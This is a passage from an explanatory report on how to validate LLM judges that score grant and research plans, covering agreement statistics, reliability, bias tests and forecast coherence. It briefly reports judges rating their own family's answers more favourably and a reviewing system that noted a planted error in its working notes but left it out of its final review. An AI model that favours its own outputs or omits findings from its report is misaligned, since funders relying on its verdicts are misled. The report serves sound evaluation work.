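| 2 | 6, 7 | 6, 8 | 4, 5 |
| 3 | 4, 5 | 3, 7 | 6, 7 |
| 4 | 2, 3 | 4, 2 | 8, 9 |
| Between items | 13.3 | 7.3 | 13.3 |
| Between repeats | 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| CWS | 26.7 | 1.5 | 26.7 |

Reviewer B's scores change almost as much between readings as between plans. Someone scoring four plans at random would do at least this well about a third of the time, so the funder has little reason to use B's labels.

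Reviewers A and C have the same excellent ratio, but they rank the plans in opposite orders. If plans 1 and 2 succeed and the others fail, C was wrong about all of them. C may be scoring a real but irrelevant property, such as a plan's length. Weiss and colleagues accept this limit, calling a high ratio necessary but not sufficient for good judgement. To detect a reviewer like C, the funder needs either outcomes or *seed questions*, which are questions whose answers the funder knows and the reviewer doesn't.

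Weiss and colleagues tested the CWS ratio on tasks with right answers. Among 20 students doing hard mental arithmetic, ranking people by CWS correlated at 0.46 with ranking them by accuracy. Among 12 experienced golfers putting at a target, the correlation was 0.68. Ranking people by how close they came to the group's average answer matched the accuracy ranking even better. But everyone doing a sum or a putt is aiming at the same target, so their errors tend to cancel out. If reviewers shared a mistaken fashion in research, their average judgement would be mistaken too.

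The ratio has a mixed record in professional settings. *Performance-based assessment of expertise* reanalysed three earlier studies of experts, including one of auditors, and reported that the ratio gave new insight into who the experts were. For *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in various weather scenarios. The three groups' ratios did not differ significantly, and pilots with more flying experience did not have higher ratios. A funder should therefore treat a low ratio as a reason to set a reviewer's labels aside, but should not rely on a high ratio to pick its best reviewer.

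Another difficulty with research plans is that people remember them. A reviewer who recalls giving a plan a 7 last week can give it a 7 again without judging it afresh. The repeats need to come weeks later, mixed in with new plans.

### What to record

If the funder has four reviewers score each of 40 plans, it should keep each reviewer's scores separately, because an average of 5 could come from four 5s or from two 2s and two 8s. It could then also check whether most of the usable labels came from one or two people, as they did in TASTE.

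First scores and revised scores belong in separate columns, with the reason for each change. Cooper and colleagues always preserve a rater's original score and hide the source of each critique. The reasons let the funder sort disagreements into misreadings, different weights and different forecasts. They also let a later reader check whether a fact or a persuasive colleague led a reviewer to change a score.

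An expert's confidence is worth recording separately for each plan. TASTE recorded it once per question, so a single answer covered three proposals that a researcher may not have understood equally well. In TASTE, strong confidence after discussion helped identify preferences that others shared. It may not help identify correct ones, since physicians' confidence in the hospital study was almost unrelated to their performance.

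Each reviewer should also score perhaps ten plans a second time. The repeats show how much of the disagreement between reviewers comes from inconsistency in each reviewer's own scoring. With fewer repeats, the estimate is very noisy.

The funder should keep the close calls and low-confidence scores even if it leaves them out of its first test. Some of the plans that received them will get money, and in five years their results will show whether the first scores or the revised ones were better, and whether the confident reviewers were right more often than the others.

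## What agreement with experts does and does not show

Suppose the funder finds that its LLM judge's scores correlate at 0.7 with its reviewers' scores, and that the reviewers' scores correlate at 0.3 with whether plans eventually succeed. The second figure is about how well experts' overall judgements predicted job performance in Kuncel and colleagues' meta-analysis. The judge's own correlation with success could then be anything from −0.47 to 0.89, so its agreement with the reviewers doesn't show that it can predict success, even though the reviewers can to some extent.

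Good Morning America describes a baseball example that Langford, Schwertman and Owens published in 2001. Among New York Yankees batters, players with more triples tended to have more base hits, and players with more base hits tended to have more home runs, but players with more triples did not tend to have more home runs. A likely reason is that triples take speed and home runs take strength.

### Where the range comes from

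Rescale the judge's scores $J$, the reviewers' scores $E$ and the outcomes $Y$ so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let $a$ be the correlation between judge and reviewers, and $b$ the correlation between reviewers and outcomes. Then split $J$ and $Y$ into a part that moves with the reviewers' scores and a part that doesn't:

$$J = aE + \sqrt{1-a^2}\,U \qquad\qquad Y = bE + \sqrt{1-b^2}\,V$$

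Here $U$ is whatever makes the judge depart from the reviewers, and $V$ is whatever the reviewers miss about success. Neither correlates with $E$. After rescaling, a correlation is just an average product, so multiplying the two expressions and averaging gives

$$r_{JY} = ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\;r_{UV}$$

Since $r_{UV}$ lies between −1 and 1, the validity of the funder's judge lies between −0.47 and 0.89. The LessWrong post *When is correlation transitive* proves this bound and shows that both extremes can occur.

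The unknown is $r_{UV}$, which measures whether the judge tends to be right when it disagrees with the reviewers. If the judge has only learned to imitate them, its disagreements are noise, $r_{UV}$ is zero, and its validity is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, lower than the reviewers' 0.3. The judge's validity is higher than the reviewers' if $r_{UV}$ is above about 0.13, and negative if $r_{UV}$ is below about −0.31.

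The 0.21 applies only to a judge that knows just what the experts know and has no better way than they do of using that knowledge. In the hospital study, the best language models read the same case descriptions as the physicians but predicted more accurately.

The product $ab$ is also a reasonable guess when the funder knows nothing else, because it is the average over all the ways the three sets of scores could be arranged. But the funder usually knows something about the judge. For example, a judge that searches for earlier failed trials, which the reviewers had no time to look up, probably has a positive $r_{UV}$. A judge that gives extra points to fashionable topics could have a negative $r_{UV}$ if those topics are already crowded.

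The table shows the possible range for other values, with the imitator's validity in brackets.

| Judge's correlation with experts | Experts correlate 0.3 with outcomes | Experts correlate 0.6 with outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.68 to 0.98 (0.15) | −0.39 to 0.99 (0.30) |
| 0.7 | −0.47 to 0.89 (0.21) | −0.15 to 0.99 (0.42) |
| 0.9 | −0.15 to 0.69 (0.27) | 0.19 to 0.89 (0.54) |

Closer agreement with experts raises the lowest possible correlation between the judge's scores and outcomes. When the experts are weak, it also lowers the highest possible correlation, because a judge that rarely departs from them can correct few of their mistakes. According to R-bloggers' *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least*, two known correlations determine the sign of the third only if their squares add up to more than 1. If the experts' scores correlate with outcomes at 0.3, the judge's scores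 would have to correlate with the experts' at more than 0.95 before the funder could be sure that the judge's scores correlated positively with outcomes.

Even these ranges assume that both correlations come from the same plans and the same reviewers. Safer and Watson (2008), in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, work out how strong two correlations must be to guarantee a third correlation of a given size, with the aim of linking variables measured in different studies. A funder will often have correlations from different studies too. If the 0.7 comes from legal memos and the 0.3 from medical grants, the formula doesn't apply to either kind of document.

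### The same problem with yes-or-no verdicts

Suppose the reviewers and the judge each look at 100 pairs of plans and pick the plan in each pair that they think will do better. The reviewers are right on 65 pairs, and the judge agrees with them on 75. Each pair has only two options, so exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. The judge's accuracy therefore depends on how many of the 25 disagreements it gets right.

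| | Both right | Both wrong | Only judge right | Only reviewers right | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge wins every disagreement | 65 | 10 | 25 | 0 | 90% |
| Judge departs at random | 49 | 26 | 9 | 16 | about 58% |
| Judge loses every disagreement | 40 | 35 | 0 | 25 | 40% |

If the experts' accuracy is $e$ and the agreement rate is $A$, the judge's accuracy must be between $|A + e - 1|$ and $1 - |A - e|$. The upper limit is 100% only when $A$ equals $e$, so if experts are right 60% of the time, a perfect judge agrees with them 60% of the time. A funder that required at least 75% agreement would reject the perfect judge, and any judge it accepted would be at most 85% accurate.

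Even when the pass mark is how often experts agree with one another, a perfect judge can fail. If two experts are each right on 60% of pairs and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree with each other on only 52% of pairs. A perfect judge agrees with each of them on 60%, so it passes. But experts often learn from the same textbooks and follow the same fashions. If shared mistakes raise their agreement to 77%, the perfect judge still agrees with each of them on only 60% of pairs and looks clearly worse than a human.

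The same reasoning applies to TASTE's 77% agreement. Two experts who are equally accurate, do better than chance and make unrelated mistakes would each need to be right about 87% of the time to agree that often. With shared mistakes, they could agree just as often but be right much less often.

### Noise in the experts' scores

Random error in the experts' scores lowers their correlation with everything else, including the judge's scores. The standard formula is

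$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{R_J R_E}$$

where $R_J$ and $R_E$ are the reliabilities of the judge's and the expert's scores, each measured as the correlation between two parallel sets of scores. Suppose the judge's scores would correlate at 0.8 with a reviewer's if neither had any noise. If the judge's reliability is 0.9 and the reviewer's is 0.5, the funder will observe a correlation of only 0.54.

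Dividing the observed correlation by $\sqrt{R_E}$ corrects for the reviewer's noise. If the funder wants to know how good the judge's scores are, it shouldn't also correct for the judge's noise, because that noise will still be there when it uses the scores. The corrected correlation still only measures agreement with the reviewers' opinion, and doesn't show whether that opinion predicts success.

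Averaging experts' scores also reduces noise, which leads to a common misreading. In *IdeaScientist*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes machine learning research proposals, and used LLM judges to score the proposals. To check the judges, they had two human experts score 50 proposals from nine systems. The experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.56, and the three best judges' scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59. Liu and colleagues concluded that the judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, and called the judges a "reasonable proxy for expert assessment."

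But the judges had an easier target. Each expert faced another expert's noisy scores, while the judges faced an average in which some of the noise had cancelled out. A fair comparison would ask how well a third expert, similar to the first two, would match that average. The third expert would correlate at 0.56 with each of the others. The average of two standardised scores that correlate at 0.56 has a variance of (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.56) / 4 = 0.78, so the expected correlation is

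$$\frac{0.56}{\sqrt{0.78}} \approx 0.63$$

All three judges fall short of this. The reverse conversion gives them an estimated correlation of about 0.45 to 0.52 with a single expert, compared with 0.56 between the two experts. The conversion is approximate because these figures are averages over seven aspects of quality.

The sample is also small, at 50 proposals, so a correlation of 0.56 could plausibly reflect a true value anywhere from 0.33 to 0.73. The best judges scored slightly below a typical expert, but the study can't show whether they really are worse.

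The five LLM judges in the study agreed with one another more than with the experts. Each judge's scores correlated at 0.67 to 0.78 with the average of the other four, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.63 between a typical pair of judges. Something pushes the models' scores in the same direction without affecting the experts' scores as much. It could be an insight the experts lack or a bias the models share, and measuring more agreement wouldn't show which.

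### Fair comparisons with human agreement

A funder can test the judge fairly by comparing it with individual experts. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues did this in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026), using 2,267 recent applications to two British research councils. Their best model, Gemma 3 27B, scored each application ten times with varied prompts, and they averaged the scores. The figures below are rank correlations, averaged over four funding calls.

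| | Model with the experts' average | Model with one expert | One expert with another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside reviewers | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Members of the funding panel | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.38 |

For the outside reviewers, the middle column shows that the model did somewhat worse than another reviewer, although comparing only the first and last columns would suggest that it had matched the humans. The model did far worse than another panel member, but that comparison puts it at a disadvantage. The panel members had already seen the reviewers' scores and comments, so some of their agreement came from reading the same opinions. The model had only the "vision" and "approach" sections of each application.

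The reviewers' low agreement also limits how closely any judge can match a single reviewer. If two reviewers correlate at 0.24, a judge that captured exactly what reviewers have in common, with no noise, would correlate with either one at only √0.24 = 0.49. The model's 0.19 is about 39% of that ceiling, and another reviewer's 0.24 is about 49%.

The other fair method is to compare a human with the same kind of averaged target as the judge. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked five models' answers to 200 exam-style medical questions as correct or incorrect. The best LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' consensus about as well as a typical physician did. Its kappa was 0.69, while physicians averaged 0.71 when each was compared with the consensus of the other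 nine. Pairs of physicians agreed with an average kappa of 0.61, so comparing the judge's score with that figure would make the judge look better than a physician.

A model can also exceed the level of agreement between humans without judging better than they do. Han and colleagues compared each of 54 models with individual annotators, who agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.80, and classed four models as more consistent with the humans than the humans were with each other. They note that this could mean either that the models are more reliable or that they oversimplify complex cases. A judge with less random noise than a person will agree with people more than another person would, even if it shares all their mistakes.

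### When there is no single correct label

Correcting for noise treats every disagreement between reviewers as error, but some disagreements arise because the question has more than one reasonable answer. For example, when reviewers are asked whether a plan is "feasible", one may take it to mean feasible on the proposed budget, while another may take it to mean feasible if the funder adds a year. A reviewer who sees both readings has to pick one if the form allows only yes or no.

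*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls such questions *indeterminate* and separates three reasons why ratings vary. Raters may read the item differently, make mistakes, or have to choose between answers they consider equally reasonable because the form requires it. This forced choice can make the standard test pick the wrong judge.

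Suppose 60 of the funder's 100 plans are clearly feasible or clearly not, and either answer is reasonable for the other 40. The reviewers answer "yes" on all 40. Judge A sees every plan exactly as the reviewers do, but answers "no" when both answers are reasonable, so it agrees with the reviewers on 60 plans. Judge B gets 20 of the clear plans wrong and doesn't notice that any are open to interpretation, but it happens to answer "yes" on those 40. It agrees with the reviewers on 80 plans, so the funder picks Judge B. If the form had asked everyone to tick all the reasonable answers, Judge A would have matched the reviewers on all 100 plans and Judge B on only 40.

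In the first version of their study, Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate whether online comments were toxic. In the worst case, the judge chosen by the usual agreement test performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers. In a later version, with nine models and 11 rating tasks, the largest gap was 31%. Both versions still measured performance against human opinion, although they used a fuller record of it.

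A funder can reduce the problem by defining "feasible" more tightly, adding an "it depends" option, or letting reviewers tick more than one answer. For forecasts, a funder can instead ask reviewers for a probability. A plan will either succeed or not, but nobody knows which yet, and if the chances are even, neither "yes" nor "no" is a correct label today. Probabilities also keep information that a majority vote discards. The majority label is "yes" whether three of four reviewers lean slightly that way or all four are certain.

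### What the two measures have in common

Agreement with experts shows that two sets of ratings match, but both can measure the wrong thing. Chehbouni and colleagues give the example of SummEval, a well-known collection of news summaries with human ratings. Its annotators looked at five summaries side by side and rated the fluency of each from 1 to 5, using a definition that covered grammar and the quality of individual sentences.

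Later studies compared LLM judges with those ratings but gave the judges different instructions. One used a scale from 1 to 3 and its own definition of fluency, which included spelling and word choice. Another asked the judge to choose the more fluent of two summaries or to give a score from 1 to 10, without defining fluency. A high correlation in such a study shows that the judge's scores rise and fall with the annotators' scores, but it isn't clear that both measure fluency. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that models often use their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in their instructions.

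Grant scores may have the same problem. Thelwall and colleagues describe an earlier test of Gemma 3 27B on 142 Swedish medical proposals from 1994. The model's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.33 when it read only titles and summaries, and at 0.24 when it read the full texts. The sample is too small to be sure that the difference is real. But if a model agrees with experts just as well without reading the methods, the funder has reason to doubt that the agreement has much to do with the methods.

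An agreement figure can also leave out important behaviour, such as how often a judge abstains. In the medical study, raters could abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, two of the judges whose ratings were closest to the physicians', each rated 19,000 answers and never abstained. Philipp and colleagues calculated kappa only from answers where neither side had abstained, so the models' lack of caution could not lower their scores.

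A model that never abstains isn't always overconfident, since it may correctly mark a paediatrics question that a neurologist would pass on. But unlike the physicians, these two models didn't become more cautious as the questions got harder, so the funder would get a definite verdict on every plan. That includes the plans that no reviewer felt able to judge, which may well be the most unusual ones. The funder should count these plans separately and look at the judge's verdicts on them, since they would otherwise drop out of the comparison.

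In the same study, four of the five models that had both written and marked answers also rated their own answers more favorably than models from other families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. The overall agreement figure did not show this bias. If many applicants draft their plans with the model that the funder uses as its judge, high agreement with experts on older, human-written plans won't reveal the bias.

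### What agreement is good for

Agreement is still evidence about accuracy when experts do better than chance. If a judge departs from the experts at random, its expected accuracy is $Ae + (1-A)(1-e)$, where $A$ is its rate of agreement with the experts and $e$ is their accuracy. Expected accuracy rises with agreement whenever $e$ is above one half, and it rises faster when the experts are more accurate. If the experts are right 90% of the time, increasing agreement from 60% to 75% raises the judge's expected accuracy from 58% to 70%. If they are right 65% of the time, the same increase raises it only from 53% to about 58%.

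Agreement with experts is most informative on questions they answer well. Reviewers can usually tell when a sample is too small or a control group is missing. A judge that often contradicts several careful reviewers on such points is probably bad, and the funder can discard it without waiting five years. In Han and colleagues' test, 18 of the 54 models failed to reach a correlation of 0.80 with the human scores. The task was to compare an answer with a reference answer. People do this reliably, so failing is a good reason to reject a judge, but passing is only weak evidence that the judge can forecast.

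Some funders draw at random among applications that pass an initial review, because they doubt that reviewers can rank them any further. To help these funders, a model only has to choose better than chance. Thelwall and colleagues argue that if a model's scores tend to agree with expert scores, using them should fund better proposals than a random draw. This follows only if the experts' scores are better than random among those applications, and if the model isn't agreeing with them for the wrong reasons.

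Sometimes the goal is to predict the expert's opinion. An applicant who wants to know what reviewers will object to needs a judge that predicts their objections, including those that come from prejudice. A funder may want to save reviewers' time without changing what its reviews measure. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical method for this purpose. It treats an LLM judge's score as human preference plus the effects of features such as length or tone, and uses a small number of human ratings to estimate and remove those effects.

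A gap between human and model ratings can reflect a bias of the model, a harmless difference or a bias of the humans. If the goal is agreement, the funder should correct the model judge only where it differs from people. For example, if the reviewers and the judge favour longer plans to the same degree, removing the judge's preference for length would make it agree with the reviewers less. But if the goal is to predict success, and length is unrelated to success, removing that preference would improve the judge's predictions.

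The British grant figures give a rough idea of how much a panel would lose by replacing a reviewer with a model. Suppose three reviewers score each application and the scores of any two correlate at 0.24. Their average score then correlates at about 0.70 with the opinion that reviewers share. With only two reviewers, the correlation falls to 0.62. Adding Gemma 3 27B, whose scores correlate at 0.19 with each reviewer's, raises it to 0.66 if the model's scores are rescaled to the same spread as the reviewers'. The model would recover a little over half of what the third reviewer contributed, at very little cost. The value of recovering the shared opinion depends on how well it predicts success.

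The last table combines these readings for two-way choices. High agreement is 90% and low agreement is 60%, while good experts are right 90% of the time and weak ones 60%. The percentages in the table show the range of accuracy the judge could have. Before calling agreement low, the funder should check how often its experts agree with one another.

| | High agreement | Low agreement |
|---|---|---|
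| Experts known to predict well | The judge predicts well too (80% to 100%). | The judge is clearly worse than the experts (50% to 70%). Reject it. |
| Experts known to predict poorly | The judge has mostly copied a weak forecaster (50% to 70%). | The judge could be terrible or perfect (20% to 100%). Only outcomes can show which. |
| Experts of unknown accuracy | The judge can stand in for the experts' opinion. Its accuracy is as unknown as theirs. | The judge can't stand in for the experts. Either side could be the better forecaster, so examine the disagreements and keep both sets of scores until outcomes arrive. |

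## Checks that need no outcome data

If an LLM judge gives the same plan a 4 on Monday and a 7 on Tuesday, at least one of those scores is wrong, however the plan turns out. The funder can look for failures like this without waiting for outcomes, using only the judge, some plans and a few edited copies.

| Check | What it can detect | The judge fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Score the same plan again | Random variation | Repeat scores for one plan differ about as much as scores for different plans |
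| Swap the order of a pair | Preference for a position | Swapping changes more verdicts than repeating the same order does |
| Reword, reformat or pad a plan | Rewards for style or length | The score moves by more than it does between repeats |
| Plant a serious defect | Blindness to flaws | The score falls no further than it does after a harmless edit |
| Compare pairs with an undisputed winner | Inability to tell good from bad | It often misses the winner |
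| Ask for related probabilities | Forecasts that contradict each other | It rates a plan likelier to succeed than a step the plan needs |

The judge's verdict should stay the same when the funder repeats an evaluation, swaps the order of the plans or rewords them, because none of this changes the plans' merits. But a judge that gave every plan a 6 would also pass these checks. The funder therefore also needs checks that require the judge to detect a difference, using plans with planted defects and pairs in which one plan is clearly better.

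### Scoring the same plan again

*Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on six real applications to a British research council and copies that the researchers had deliberately made worse. GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that they could run offline, scored each version from 1 to 6 using three methods: reading the whole application at once, reviewing it section by section, and playing a "council" of five characters, such as a cost analyst and a methodological sceptic.

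They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that came from differences between versions rather than from repeated runs. Reliability was 0.14 when the model read the whole application, 0.50 when it went section by section, and 0.11 for the council. In the whole-application condition, two scores for the same version typically differed by about a point.

Reliability sets a limit on validity. Split a score $X$ into a stable part $T$, which is the average over endless runs, and noise that changes from run to run and has nothing to do with the outcome $Y$. Reliability $R$ is the variance of $T$ divided by the variance of $X$. Since only $T$ can correlate with the outcome,

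$$r_{XY} = \sqrt{R}\;r_{TY} \le \sqrt{R}$$

A single score with a reliability of 0.14 therefore can't have a correlation with success above 0.37, even if its stable part predicts success perfectly. If the stable part had a correlation of 0.3 with success, the single score would have a correlation of 0.11.

Averaging $k$ runs raises the reliability from $R$ to $kR/(1+(k-1)R)$. Fifteen runs would raise it from 0.14 to 0.71, and the limit on validity from 0.37 to 0.84. Poor repeatability is therefore a good reason to reject a judge's single scores, but the judge may still be usable if the funder pays for more runs.

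Good repeatability doesn't show that a judge is right. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models repeatedly score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. One or two runs were enough for a reliability of 0.80, which would allow a validity of up to 0.89. But the models' scores correlated with human scores at only 0.47 to 0.56, partly because the human scores were noisy too. The harshest and most lenient models also differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, so they couldn't both be right.

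Switching to a newer version of a model moved its scores by up to 133 points. Rescoring the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes that Sunkavalli tested. A funder could keep 20 old plans and rescore them whenever its provider updates the model.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends a reliability of at least 0.7 before comparing a judge with humans. But a fixed threshold can mislead, because reliability also depends on how much the items differ. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) simulated a judge that got 4.72% of checklist verdicts wrong and found that one common reliability statistic ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how varied the answers were.

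That statistic measures whether the items on a checklist rise and fall together, not repeatability. On a set of short answers that Zhu constructed for the test, it was 0.52 for both Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and a perfect answer key. The funder should instead rescore the plans it has to choose between, and report both the reliability and the typical difference in points between repeats.

### Scores that bunch together

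A judge may also use so little of the scale that it can't separate the plans. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated hypotheses based on the scientists' own recent papers. They returned 25,139 sets of ratings, covering novelty, feasibility and the probability that each hypothesis was true.

Three LLM judges rated the same hypotheses, and their scores clustered in the upper middle of the 1-to-9 scale. Encouraging them to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation by only 0.33 points. No judge's scores had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' scores on any of these qualities.

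Bunched scores can be correct, since the hypotheses may have been similar. A funder can also rank plans by small differences if they are repeatable. But if 60 of its 100 plans get a 7, the funder can't pick 10 without more runs or direct comparisons.

Training on the scientists' ratings helped more than changing the instructions. A model that Bao and colleagues trained for biology chose the same hypothesis as the scientist in 62% to 69% of pairs, depending on which quality was being judged. Those figures measure agreement with the scientists, who were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own.

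### Swapping, rewording and lengthening

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested eight models on pairs of answers designed to mislead judges. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of verdicts for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, and 12% to 15% for several versions of MiniMax. More accurate models changed their verdicts less often. As in TASTE, some of these changes may be random, so the funder should also repeat the pairs in their original order.

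A useful variation is to show the judge two identical copies of a plan, because the only right verdict is a tie. This doesn't replace swapping the order of two different plans. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical answers. But on 58 of 60 pairs of equally good answers with different wording, it chose the answer in the same position before and after the swap.

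Rewording checks have so far used small samples. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) describe software that reformats, paraphrases, lengthens and shortens text, which they tried on four judges and four benchmarks. Changes to blank lines, spacing or indentation usually caused more errors than paraphrasing did. On school essays scored from 1 to 6, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave only four of ten paraphrased essays the expected score. But a judge that was already wrong about the original essay would also fail this test. The funder can isolate the effect of the wording by comparing the judge's score for a paraphrased plan with its score for the original.

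The check should also include rewording the instructions. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the rubric, the models' ranking from harshest to most lenient changed little for the Portuguese essays (a rank correlation of 0.89) but much more for a set of English essays (0.56).

To test whether a model scores longer text higher, the funder can add sentences that contain no new information. Yang, Hou and Yang added stock padding, and on their measure the bias was 0.55 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

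### Planting a defect

Thorne and colleagues planted 42 kinds of defect in their applications, such as inflated budgets, impossible timetables and missing staff. About 21% of reviews criticised the planted defect or an obvious consequence of it. The table gives the detection rates, with partial detections counted as half.

| Planted defect | Whole application | Section by section | Council |
|---|---|---|---|
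| Mismatch with the funding call | 36% | 53% | 32% |
| Budget | 27% | 39% | 31% |
| Timetable | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| Team | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Impact | 5% | 32% | 4% |
| Clarity | 1% | 15% | 3% |

The low detection rates for clarity problems may not matter much, since an unexplained abbreviation rarely ruins a project. Missing most of the broken budgets and timetables is more serious. A stronger model may do much better, and the funder can check by running the same test on its own judge.

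These detection rates are hard to interpret alone, because a reviewer that flagged everything would detect every defect. The section-by-section reviewer found the most defects, but it also gave scores about 1.2 points lower than the others. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) addresses this problem by comparing edits that break a paper's reasoning with edits that leave it sound.

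The funder could make two copies of a plan that allows four years to recruit 2,000 patients at 10 a week. One copy allows only two years, and the other has a harmless change of similar length. If the judge's score falls by the same amount for both, it probably hasn't detected that two years is too short.

Checking the score as well as the comments is useful because a judge may notice a defect without acting on it. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports a test on 115 papers that each contained one planted error. The best reviewing system mentioned the error in 27% of its reviews, and three others did so in 15% to 21%. Sometimes the best system identified the error in its working notes but left it out of the final review.

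### Pairs with a clear winner

If a judge can't tell an excellent plan from a hopeless one, the funder shouldn't trust it to compare plans of similar quality. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) required each judge to pick the better answer in at least 80% of 100 pairs with a clear gap in quality. Two other models had scored the answers in each pair at least 2.5 points apart on a 10-point scale, so which answer counted as better depended on those models' scores.

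Usami and colleagues avoided this by writing answers to tasks with several requirements. The better answer met every requirement the worse one met, plus at least one more. A funder can do something similar by removing the control group from a copy of a sound plan.

They also found that making a judge more cautious can make it miss real differences. With the usual instructions, Qwen2.5-32B expressed a preference in 26% of comparisons between equally good answers. Stricter instructions reduced this to zero, but the model then picked an answer that met one extra requirement only 50% of the time, down from 94%. A funder that tested only for false preferences would have chosen the stricter instructions.

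A model can also do well overall and still be weak in one area. In a later test on 485 pairs, another model passed overall, but under strict instructions it chose the better answer in only 58 of the 154 pairs about following precise instructions. The funder should therefore report results separately for budgets, methods and timetables.

### Do the probabilities fit together?

A funder can sometimes prove that a judge's probabilities contradict each other. Suppose the kidney disease plan can succeed only if it recruits enough patients and its marker works. The judge estimates a 60% chance of recruiting enough patients, and a 50% chance that the marker works if recruitment succeeds. The chance of both is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, so the plan's chance of success can't be higher than that. If the judge estimates 45% for the whole plan, at least one of the three estimates is wrong, though the funder can't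 tell which.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, list ten such rules. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, and an event can't be more likely than something it implies.

Researchers measure how serious the contradictions are by treating the probabilities as prices for bets and calculating how much someone could win for certain. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, describe a model that gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to a share's return landing in two neighbouring ranges, but 0.8167 to its landing in the combined range. Someone could buy a bet paying one dollar on each of the two ranges for a total of about 78 cents, and sell one on the combined range for about 82 cents. The payouts would always cancel, leaving a profit of more than 3 cents.

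Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models related questions like these about stock returns, each in a separate session. The guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models also forecast more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Paleka and colleagues had found that, in older models, some checks, including one on conditional probabilities, correlated with accuracy at more than 0.9, while others barely correlated with it.

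These results make coherence a promising way to compare models before outcomes arrive, but they don't show that a coherent forecast is accurate. A forecaster can be coherent while being certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. More capable models may just be better at both probability and forecasting. Some of the 15 models may also have seen the stock returns in training, which would have improved their accuracy scores.

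Removing contradictions from a judge's forecasts may not make them much more accurate. Suppose a judge gives a plan a 70% chance of success and a 50% chance of failure, and the funder changes these to 60% and 40% so that they add up to 100%. The total squared error falls only slightly, from 0.34 to 0.32 if the plan succeeds and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it fails. If the plan succeeds, the forecast of success is also less accurate than it was before the change.

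Paleka and colleagues tried removing contradictions automatically and found no improvement in accuracy. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had better results with a forecaster based on GPT-5.1. The table shows how different methods changed its Brier score (lower is better).

| Method | Change in Brier score | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent numbers | −2.8% | All removed |
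| Ask a language model to reconcile them | +4.0% | All removed |
| Average ten runs | −6.6% | About half removed |
| Train a model to reconcile them using the forecaster's reasoning | −9.3% | More than 80% removed |

Without the forecaster's reasoning, the trained model's improvement fell to 2.7%. The reasoning probably helps because it gives clues about which of the conflicting numbers is wrong. The training also used questions with known answers, and the funder has no such answers for its own plans. When the judge contradicts itself on a plan, the funder can still read the judge's reasoning on that plan more carefully.

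### Why a panel of judges helps less than it seems

Averaging several judges removes errors that are independent, but not errors that they share. Suppose each of $k$ judges has errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges correlate at $\rho$. The variance of their total error is $k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $k^2$ gives the variance of the average's error:

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

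Adding judges shrinks only the second term. If each judge is typically wrong by 1.5 points, the average of nine independent judges is typically wrong by 0.5. If their errors correlate at 0.39, the average is typically wrong by about 1.0, and even the average of an unlimited number of such judges would be wrong by 0.94. The nine correlated judges give the same variance as $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$, or about 2.2, independent judges.

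The 0.39 figure comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first supported, contradicted or was neutral towards the second. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right only 91% of the time.

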